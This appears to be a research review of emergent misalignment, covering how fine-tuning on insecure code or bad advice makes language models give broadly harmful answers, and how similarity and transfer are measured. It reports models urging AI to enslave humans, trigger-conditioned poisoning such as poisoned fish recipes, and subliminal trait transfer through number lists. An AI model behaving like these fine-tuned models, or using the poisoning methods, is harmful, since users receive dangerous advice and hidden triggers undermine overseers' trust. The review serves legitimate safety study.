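# Does Topical Similarity Predict Behavioural Transfer Between Training Data and Models?

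## The question, and how similarity and transfer are measured

Behavioural transfer occurs when training changes how a language model behaves on inputs unlike the training examples. For example, a firm might train a chatbot on its customer-service logs to improve its customer service. The chatbot may also flatter people more or give worse medical advice, even if the logs contain nothing about medicine.

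Ideally, anyone who holds a dataset would know which behaviours it will change before paying for the training run. A natural approach is to test the model on the dataset's subject, for example on tax if the data concern tax. This assumes that topical similarity (how far two texts are about the same subject, as judged by their words, by numerical summaries of their meaning or by a reader) predicts transfer. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and a fair part of the disagreement arises because they use the same terms for different measurements.

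A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, here called the starting model, to make the responses in a smaller, chosen dataset more probable. Much of the research on openly available models uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million numbers, a rank-32 add-on has only 256,000.

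In distillation, one model, the teacher, trains another, the student. The teacher may write responses that the student trains on as ordinary text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses "distillation" only for closer supervision, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, or writes its own responses while the teacher scores each token. The question is which of the teacher's traits appear in the student. A trait is a behavioural tendency, such as naming owls as a favourite animal or giving harmful advice.

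As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers use these vectors, called activations, to compare how a particular model represents two texts, regardless of their wording. To measure transfer, researchers may have tens of thousands of answers to score, so they give each question and answer to a second language model, called an LLM judge, with a scoring rubric. Most of the transfer figures in this field come from LLM judges.

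### The insecure-code experiment

A result from Jan Betley and colleagues made the question pressing. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks. In the training data, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the assistant always supplies code with security holes, without warning the user, who never asked for insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the published paper, the dataset held 6,000 synthetic tasks, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. This is ordinary learning, but the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a fixed set of questions unrelated to code, against 0% for the original. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. Betley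 and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, as Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Both control datasets cover the same subject as the original insecure code, and the three would be hard to tell apart with a keyword search. Dubiński and colleagues have since found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the teaching dataset does give misaligned answers when the test prompts carry cues from the training prompts. On ordinary questions, though, the contrast between the datasets remains, and topic cannot explain it.

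The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced it with code, then produced it with incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The incorrect-advice datasets produced more misalignment than the code did. Wang and colleagues find the effect surprising because people describe the training task ("producing insecure code") in different words from the result ("being generally evil"). A developer who had screened the code data by subject would have tested the model's programming, found it worse, and had no reason to test anything else.

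### What is being compared with what

"Do the data resemble the behaviour?" can mean at least three things, and some papers that seem to contradict each other address different versions of the question.

One way to measure similarity is to compare the training text with the target behaviour. The answer depends on the level of description. A Python function with an injection flaw and praise for a dictator are not similar in subject, but they are more similar as things a malicious assistant might produce. A person has to choose the level, and it is easy to choose it after seeing whether the behaviour transferred.

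Another approach compares the training text with the evaluation prompt. The researcher picks one behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, and tests which prompts produce it. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each test question is from the training data and how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer is. Even a dataset that looks nothing like the behaviour can be closer to some prompts than to others.

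Comparing the teacher's trait with the student's applies to distillation. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible relation to that trait. For example, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. The two traits match exactly, but the numbers that carry the trait have no topic in common with owls.

An experiment with number lists therefore does not refute a correlation between prompt distance and harm. The three main positions are that closeness to the training data predicts transfer, that the data's content predicts it poorly, and that transfer follows the direction in which the data shift a particular model's activations (a direction researchers can also add by hand, as a steering vector). The best evidence for each position comes from a different one of these comparisons.

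### Measuring similarity

The crudest measure counts shared words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in two texts, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Common words swamp this count, so a standard refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), gives a word $w$ in a document $d$ the weight

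$$\text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often $w$ occurs in $d$, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. A word found in every document gets weight zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. Each text becomes a long list of weights, a vector, and one compares two texts by the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

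A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Word counts miss paraphrase. "Which knot is safest for abseiling?" and "How should a climber tie in to the rope?" share no words. An embedding model addresses this by mapping each text to a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The same cosine then measures how similar two vectors are.

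Suppose a dataset has two examples, represented by the vectors $(1, 6, 0)$ and $(5, 2, 0)$. Their average, the centroid, is $(3, 4, 0)$. A test prompt is at $(4, 3, 0)$. Multiplying the matching entries of the prompt and centroid and adding the results gives $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 24$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so their cosine is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. A different prompt at $(0, 3, 4)$ also has length 5, but its product with the centroid is 12, so its cosine is $12/25 = 0.48$.

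Comparing a prompt with a whole dataset requires a further choice. The first prompt scores 0.96 against the centroid. Averaging its cosines with the two examples separately gives 0.84, and taking only the closer example gives 0.97. With real data the choice can matter a great deal. If half a dataset concerns boats and half concerns tax, the centroid lies somewhere in between, and a question about boats may look distant from the average while nearly duplicating a training example. Nearest-neighbour similarity avoids that. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, compute it from the embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the target problems and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ of the source problems as

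$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le j \le m} \cos(t_i, s_j).$$

In words: for each target problem find its closest source problem, then average those best matches.

Their figures give a feel for the scale. Mathematics problems on the same topic as the target, but with a different method of solution, scored 0.739 by nearest neighbour and 0.458 when averaged over all pairs. Problems that shared the method but not the topic scored 0.705 and 0.437. By TF-IDF the nearest-neighbour scores were 0.260 and 0.232. Changing the measure moves the number far more than changing the data does, so a similarity of 0.7 means little until one knows which measure produced it. (In this experiment the less similar problems produced more transfer.)

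A researcher can also have a language model label the texts. Askin and colleagues sort prompts by domain, such as medicine or sport, and by task, such as advising or summarising. Goudarzi and colleagues had three LLM judges label the method in each worked solution and kept a problem only if all three agreed. Such labels can distinguish texts that an embedding places close together, but somebody must choose the categories beforehand, and the labels will miss any category nobody thought of.

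Activation distance uses the starting model itself as the measuring instrument. Li and colleagues run the starting model on every training prompt, record the activations in a middle layer at the prompt's last token, and average them into a centroid $\mu$. For a test prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$ the distance is

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \mu),$$

so the two prompts in the worked example would lie at distances of 0.04 and 0.52. This number belongs to one model at one layer, and another model may place the same texts differently. It is also not purely topical. Activations reflect the format of a prompt and the kind of request it makes along with its subject, so a finding that activation distance predicts transfer is not yet a finding that topic does.

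All of these measures can be taken before any fine-tuning. Influence estimates are a different kind of measure, because they estimate how much a single training example changes a given behaviour rather than similarity.

### Measuring transfer

The simplest way to measure transfer is to ask the model many questions and calculate $r$, the fraction of answers that show the behaviour. The starting model may already show the behaviour sometimes, so the relevant quantity is the change, $r(M') - r(M)$, where $M$ is the starting model and $M'$ is the fine-tuned one.

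Rates need samples, and small effects need a lot of them. A finer instrument is the log-probability gain. Fix a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that expresses the trait, and compute

$$\log p_{M'}(y \mid x) - \log p_{M}(y \mid x).$$

If fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer "owl" from 1% to 4%, the gain in log probability is $\log 4$, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Most sampled answers would still name some other animal, so this measure detects shifts that a rate would miss. However, it applies to one chosen string, and a model can become more likely to produce a given harmful sentence without becoming noticeably more harmful in use.

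The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the share of answers that are misaligned but coherent. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and again on coherence. Askin and colleagues, like most of the field, count an answer if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence condition excludes gibberish, because fine-tuning can break a model without making it misaligned.

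Details of the definition change the result. In *Position*, a critique of evidence standards in this area, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) generated 1,200 answers from one fine-tuned model. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. They report a misalignment rate of 5.88% of coherent answers, which would be 4.5% of all answers. Li and colleagues don't use a threshold. They average a harmfulness score that runs from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil), the reverse of the alignment scale.

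The number of times each question is asked matters even more. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked several fine-tuned models 350 questions each and reported both a single run and the most harmful answer out of ten. Every fine-tuned model looked worse on the worst-of-ten measure, and the one fine-tuned on insecure code reached 65%. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the worst of ten would be harmful 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Because the same model can score so differently on the two measures, they should never share a column in a table.

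### What distorts the numbers

Loss of coherence can distort the measured rate even after the filter has removed incoherent answers, because the answers that remain may be few and unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues resample incoherent answers instead of dropping them, which keeps the number of answers steady but still measures only coherent ones. A model may also give bad advice because it has become less capable. Testing its ordinary knowledge and reasoning before and after training helps check for this but cannot rule it out.

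Spill-over is a second problem. A model fine-tuned on code will sometimes answer "hey I feel bored" with a Python script. The judge prompt that Gupta and colleagues reproduce sets such answers aside under a separate label, CODE. Wang and colleagues do not count code as misaligned either, which they give as one likely reason their insecure-code models scored lower than their bad-advice models. Spill-over can also inflate a rate. If a test set for dangerous content includes requests for malware, a model that learned to write insecure code may do badly on those items by doing what it learned, without any transfer.

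Some prompts leave little or no room for a harmful answer. Even a thoroughly misaligned model will usually just translate a sentence into French when asked. To exclude such prompts, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of user conversations, gave them to a small model instructed to be evil, and kept only the 822 that produced a clearly harmful reply. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt leaves for a harmful answer. They found that prompts with more room had higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning.

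Li and colleagues used four datasets, three of bad advice and one of insecure code. For the bad-advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so a correlation between closeness and harm could partly reflect the greater room these prompts leave for misbehaviour. They found no such pattern for insecure code, which makes it the cleaner test of whether similarity predicts harm.

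Judge error is the best documented distortion. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers and found that replacing one OpenAI judge with a newer one raised a misalignment rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. For a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.87% or 42.00% depending only on whether a score exactly on the boundary counted as misaligned, apparently because the judge gave that score so often. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score gave 32.71% under either rule. The wording of the standard judge prompt is also a problem, because it includes "I am worried it might be harmful for humans" before the judge is shown anything.

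Comparison with human scores is only moderately reassuring. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with their judge's, about the same as the agreement between that judge and two other language models. Random errors of this size would make a real relationship between similarity and transfer harder to detect, but would not create a false one. A false relationship could appear if the judge consistently marked advice more harshly than other kinds of answer.

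The direction of an effect is much more reliable than its size. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a further round of training reduced measured misalignment by 1.6 percentage points at an alignment threshold of 20 and by 6.7 points at a threshold of 40, but at least 96% of the 75 runs showed a reduction at every threshold. A claim that one dataset transfers more than another, under the same judge and rule, is therefore much more reliable than a claim that a dataset "causes 6% misalignment". Low rates also need a baseline. Gupta and colleagues found a rate of 5.88% in a model fine-tuned only on unpopular tastes in art and music, which is higher than the 4.01% other researchers had reported for a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

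The choice of test prompts can affect measured transfer more than all of this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

### One rate, different behaviour

Even with a perfect judge and well-chosen questions, a single rate measures how often a model misbehaves but not in what ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to find out how much information a single rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them for eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological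 or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

The design answers several of the complaints above. It has 3,202 test items, where the usual evaluation has between eight and about fifty questions, and each behaviour has its own rubric. Twelve of the thirteen datasets come with a control that pairs the same prompts with good answers. Items from the training domain drop out, so a model fine-tuned on insecure code faces no malware requests, and a behaviour with fewer than 100 items left goes unreported. Two judges from different model families score everything. Domingues and colleagues express each change as a fraction of the room available for things to get worse:

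$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)},$$

where $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst rate possible. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 60% to 80%.

They then compared these profiles with the rate on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. That rate is a good measure of overall severity (its rank correlation with the average shift is 0.84 across the 104 models) but a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the median gap on the behaviour on which the two models differed most was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. In 68% of those pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

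Averaged over the eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored 0.00, but deception shifted by 0.31. A dataset of incorrect financial advice scored 0.18 and one that trained models to hallucinate scored 0.08, though the hallucination dataset caused more than twice the average shift.

The insecure code dataset, which scored zero here, gave 20% on GPT-4o. The models and the training settings both differ, and we cannot tell from the benchmark which difference matters more. Averages across the thirteen datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral lost almost seven points of general capability, so some of its score may reflect incompetence, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA barely reached the Qwen model's unusual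 architecture. Any rule that predicts transfer from the data alone has to account for the same data having very different effects across models.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. Each of its 104 models comes from a single training run, so the error bars leave out variation between runs. Deception scores were already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, and the benchmark magnifies rises by dividing them by the distance left to 100%. From a base of 60%, a rise of 17 points becomes a shift of 0.425. The rate on the eight questions is measured only after training, whereas the profile measures change from the starting model, so some of the mismatch between them may come from what the starting models already did.

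The eight-question rate accounts for 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment across these models but only 28% of the variation in deception. A similarity measure that predicts the eight-question rate well could therefore be nearly useless for predicting deception, and anyone testing it would need to measure deception separately to find out.

A model's description of itself can likewise differ from its behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. The versions fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those fine-tuned on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice picked the aligned description every time, although the legal and security versions gave harmful answers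 to more than 90% of the questions on the worst-of-ten count.

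## The case that closeness to the training data predicts transfer

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. In their account, training changes a model's answers most on inputs similar to the examples and least on inputs far from them, whether the examples teach good grammar or bad medical advice. This would explain harmful answers on a subject absent from the data, provided the model represents that subject as close to the data. If they are right, a developer can work out which prompts are most at risk before training on the data.

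A simplified case shows why one might expect this. Suppose one layer of a model turns an activation $h$ into $hW$. A training step on an example with activation $h_u$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, h_u^\top g_u$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_u$ is the error signal from the example's answer. For another prompt, with activation $h_o$, the layer's output then shifts by

$$-\eta\,(h_o \cdot h_u)\,g_u.$$

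The term in brackets measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts, and it determines how strongly the lesson carries over. The content of the lesson depends on $g_u$, and therefore on the answer. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this argument to motivate its experiments. A real model has many layers and is trained over many steps, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) splits the general case in much the same way, into a similarity term measured with the model's gradients and a term for the force and direction of the change. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the similarity term stayed fairly stable throughout training, which is necessary for a forecast made beforehand.

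### The distance experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea on six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets of five or six thousand examples each: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. They trained 12 of the 24 possible combinations of model and dataset. They always used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, rather than LoRA.

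They used the starting model's activations to measure the distance from each of their 822 chatbot prompts to the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model answered each prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. They then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and averaged the scores in each group. The Spearman correlation compares the groups' ranking by distance with their ranking by average harmfulness. It is −1 if harmfulness falls with every step away from the data, and 0 if distance and harmfulness are unrelated.

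The correlation was strongly negative in all 12 settings and averaged −0.73. On the same prompts, it averaged −0.07 for the starting models, although their scores also fluctuated, in places by more than 20 points. So the prompts near the data were not simply ones that any model answers badly. The pattern also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, though it was weaker when GPT-OSS-120B was trained on insecure code and produced little harm of any kind.

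### How strong the relationship is

The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts, and group averages usually correlate more strongly than the individual values behind them. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) recounts a classic example from the 1930 US census. Robinson showed in 1950 that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.946 across nine regions but only 0.203 across individual people.

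A rough calculation shows how much this could matter here. Suppose harmfulness changes with distance along a straight line, plus random scatter, and the correlation across single prompts is $r$. Averaging 20 prompts at similar distances cuts the variance of the scatter to a twentieth, so the correlation across groups becomes about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}}.$$

With $r = -0.23$ this gives −0.73, so a distance measure that explained only about 5% of the variation between single prompts could produce the published result. The true percentage may well be higher, because the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship. Grouping cannot create a trend where none exists, as the starting models' −0.07 confirms. The published result is good evidence that harm fades with distance on average, but poor evidence that distance can identify individual dangerous prompts.

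The main results use whichever of a model's dozens of layers gives the best correlation, which inflates the figure somewhat. Li and colleagues also report every layer, and the relationship holds across many of them, so the choice of layer probably affects the size of the correlation more than its sign. The choice of distance measure can change even the sign. With straight-line distance in place of cosine, the correlation turns positive for Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code. That model's activations nearly all point the same way (their cosines with the centre run from 0.95 to 0.99) and differ mainly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures length. This explanation is convincing, but a developer making a forecast would have to choose the measure before seeing the harm.

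The open-endedness of the prompts is a more serious problem, because it could explain part of the trend in the eight settings that use advice data. This objection doesn't apply to the four insecure-code settings, where the relationship still holds. Spill-over may affect those settings instead, because the prompts nearest to a dataset of programming tasks are presumably programming requests. Removing the in-domain prompts, as Domingues and colleagues do, would show how much of the slope remains. Random judge error, by contrast, would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

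### Ranking prompts and forecasting harm

Within one trained model, a correlation between closeness to the training prompts and harm shows which prompts get the most harmful answers, but not how harmful those answers are. If every answer became half as harmful, the correlation would be the same. Developers with a new dataset usually want to know first whether training on it will cause any harm at all, and they can't tell that from distance to the training prompts.

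In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, closeness alone does not determine transfer. The main version of the distance measure uses only the prompts, so a test question is exactly as far from a harmful dataset as from its matched control, which pairs the same prompts with good answers. Yet the controls caused almost no shift towards misalignment. The starting model also matters, since the datasets that strongly affected Ministral-3-14B left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged.

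None of this contradicts the simplified derivation, in which what the model learns depends on the answers and how far that learning transfers depends on closeness, but it does limit the sense in which transfer is predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes emergent misalignment as expected generalisation, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey. The experts faced the harder problem, since they had to foresee that a model would learn something broader than its training task. The second paper also finds that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A developer could not tell from a prompt's distance from the data which solution training will find.

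Some evidence suggests that activations can help distinguish between datasets. Developers sometimes mix harmless examples into the training data to prevent emergent misalignment, with inconsistent results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* identifies a region of activation space that predicts whether harmless examples will prevent misalignment in Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Rewriting harmless data to fall inside this region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. The method predicts the effect of data rather than prompts, but it covers only the harmless examples added as a remedy, and someone must already know that the rest of the dataset is harmful.

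### Small changes to the prompt

If a prompt's distance from the training data determines how harmful the answer is, then moving the prompt slightly closer should make the answer slightly more harmful. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of the eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end, which barely changes the meaning. They sampled 30 answers to each variant. The harmfulness scores for variants of a single question spread over 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. They also tried 100 paraphrases.

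Distance predicted almost none of this variation. The table gives the correlation between each predictor and harmfulness, averaged over the eight questions. If a distance measure predicted harmfulness well, its correlation would be strongly negative.

| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | random tokens | −0.06 | +0.53 |
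| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | random tokens | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | random tokens | −0.12 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The last column comes from a replacement that Li and colleagues devised. A distance records how far a prompt lies from the centre of the data but not on which side, and two prompts can be equally far away in quite different directions. So they looked for the direction along which harm rises. Let $x_i$ be the starting model's activation for prompt $i$, averaged over the tokens of the response, $\mu$ the corresponding centre of the training data, and $y_i$ the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score on that prompt. They chose the vector $v$ that minimises

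$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((x_i-\mu)\cdot v - y_i\big)^2 + \alpha\|v\|^2,$$

where the last term discourages extreme values. A new prompt with activation $x$ then gets the predicted score $(x-\mu)\cdot v$.

They fitted $v$ on the 822 chatbot prompts and tested it on variants of the eight questions, so memorisation does not explain the moderate correlations in the table, but these are again correlations across groups. The fit also needs the scores $y_i$, which exist only after somebody has fine-tuned the model and judged its answers. The method therefore cannot identify a harmful dataset before fine-tuning, though it could help a developer search a finished model for bad prompts.

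The failure of plain distance suggests a limit on the whole approach. Distance distinguishes a request for a poem from a question about investments, but it varies little among rewordings of one question, where other properties of the prompt matter more. Length may be one of them, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the standard test prompts substantially shifts measured misalignment.

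### The comparison with prompted personas

A popular rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning turns the model into a generally malicious character, or persona, which then misbehaves everywhere. Wang and colleagues found internal features that support this explanation. Li and colleagues reasoned that a general persona's misbehaviour should not depend on how close a prompt is to insecure code. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before fine-tuning, once when instructed to be evil and once when shown eight examples of evil answers. They used all 2,000 of their original prompts because they had chosen the subset of 822 with the help of an evil instruction.

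Distance and harm had an average correlation of −0.75 in the fine-tuned models. The correlation was −0.08 with the evil instruction and +0.43 with the eight examples. Li and colleagues conclude that prompted personas show no distance trend and that emergent misalignment differs from them.

The averages hide large differences between models. Under the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma, −0.66 for Olmo, and −0.08 and −0.28 for the two Qwen models, so the strong opposite trends in Gemma and Olmo cancel in the average. For Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a decline as fine-tuning did (−0.65), so the test cannot distinguish the two in that model. The eight examples produced strong positive correlations in Gemma and Olmo and weak ones in the Qwen models. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that fine-tuned models consistently became less harmful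 with distance from their training data, while prompted models showed no consistent pattern.

That narrower result counts against a persona that appears equally on every prompt, but few defenders of the persona account need it to do so. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear in response to cues from the training data. Such a persona would appear most often near the data and produce the same downward slope. There is also direct evidence for a persona in one of the model families tested here. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a persona direction from Qwen2.5-32B and added it to a model that shared only its pretraining, and 2.83% of that model's answers became misaligned. Whether models trained on different data share one such direction is a separate dispute. Transfer could therefore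 consist of a persona spreading, with closeness to the training data still determining where it appears.

### Predicting single prompts before training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict each prompt's score without grouping the prompts. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code, then tested the resulting models on 1,414 everyday questions or 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark.

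A regression was fitted to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score on each test prompt from the starting model's activation for that prompt, using the activation's squared projections on 150 random directions. On prompts left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. The complaint about grouping does not apply to this result, since each score belongs to a single prompt. The result also shows that the activations hold a fair amount of information about later harm.

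The regression is weaker evidence for closeness because it contains no information about the training data. It may learn which questions tend to get a harmful answer from any damaged model. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. On the two larger question sets, a question's score in the fine-tuned model had an average correlation of 0.30 with its score in the pretrained model, which had never had safety training. They also point out that this cannot be the full explanation, because every dataset would then produce the same pattern of scores across questions, and the patterns differ. The regression has the same practical limit as the fitted direction, because it needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

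Their other experiment does use the training data. For each test prompt, they calculated what share of its activation lies within the 128 main directions along which the training prompts vary. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the prompt's activation, and how well the movements of the training prompts could account for that movement. At the middle layer, using the last token, the share before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation between test prompts in how closely their movements followed those of the training prompts. With random directions in place of the 128, the figure was 3%. It fell to 26% at the final layer with the original directions, and to 25% or less when activations were averaged over the whole prompt.

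Prompts that overlap with the training data move in the same way as the training data. This supports one step in the argument from closeness, but a different experiment is needed to test the other step, from movement to harm.

### Changing the distance during training

Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four small Qwen and Llama models on harmless answers that would be harmful in another setting. For example, sharing data openly is good advice for research data but bad advice for a mobile app's user data. They wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each of three pairs of settings. After training on answers about research data, the models gave misaligned answers to between 12% and 31% of the questions about private data, up from at most 2.4%. Training on answers about selection by sex in animal breeding had a larger effect, raising the rate on questions about equality between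 men and women from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

Misalignment appeared mostly on questions close to the training topic. Qwen3-4B trained on the breeding data gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of the gender questions but only 3.8% of the privacy questions, and no model exceeded 2% on the eight standard emergent-misalignment questions. Corrective training also worked better when it matched the topic. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment on privacy questions, while 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it back to the starting rate.

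In the starting models, the training and test questions had very similar activations, and fine-tuning moved both in similar directions. Bakman and colleagues then added the average change in the training questions' activations to the test questions' activations in a model that had not been fine-tuned. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. Finally, they made the two sets of activations less alike during fine-tuning by subtracting a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations at every layer. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings.

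This is the best evidence that closeness causes transfer. But the altered models also learned less. Their average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. That may account for some of the reduction in harm, and comparing them with ordinary models stopped at a loss of 1.32 would show how much. The test questions were also written to resemble the training questions, so the experiment shows that closeness can cause transfer, but not how often it does in data that wasn't designed for the purpose.

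### How much of the distance is topic

The paired questions share their structure and some of their vocabulary, even though animal breeding and workplace equality are different subjects, as are research archives and mobile apps. Rewording the privacy questions to avoid the original words reduced the misalignment without removing it, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect. Two texts can therefore be close in activation distance with hardly any topic in common.

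The datasets in the distance experiment support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues plotted them, bad advice about medicine, sport and money clustered tightly, far from the insecure code. These three subjects have little in common, but the datasets share a form, in which a user asks for advice and gets a reckless answer. Rewriting data from an advice format into code, or the reverse, changed how much misalignment it caused. Askin and colleagues similarly find that harm spreads more evenly across subjects than across tasks.

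Topic can still matter a great deal when it distinguishes the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. All the training examples had the same format and task, so subject was the only cue that separated the poisonous recipes from the safe ones.

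Distance to the centre of that dataset would be a poor guide to the danger, because four-fifths of the recipes are harmless. A developer would need to measure distance to the poisonous recipes alone, which requires already knowing which recipes are poisonous.

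## The case that content is a poor guide: subliminal learning

A developer who reads the recipe dataset carefully can find the poison, but careful reading doesn't reveal subliminal learning, because the data are harmless and unrelated to the trait. Low topical similarity between a dataset and a behaviour therefore doesn't rule out transfer. In Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the main paper for *Nature*, compares this to some students picking up a professor's drinking and gambling habits in a class where the professor talks only about underwater basket weaving.

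### Passing on a favourite animal

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. They turned one copy of a model into a teacher, in the main experiment by giving it a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). The teacher wrote lists of numbers, and they trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on those lists.

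Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the same procedure. They use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the cat prompt. They then ask the student 50 questions like "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

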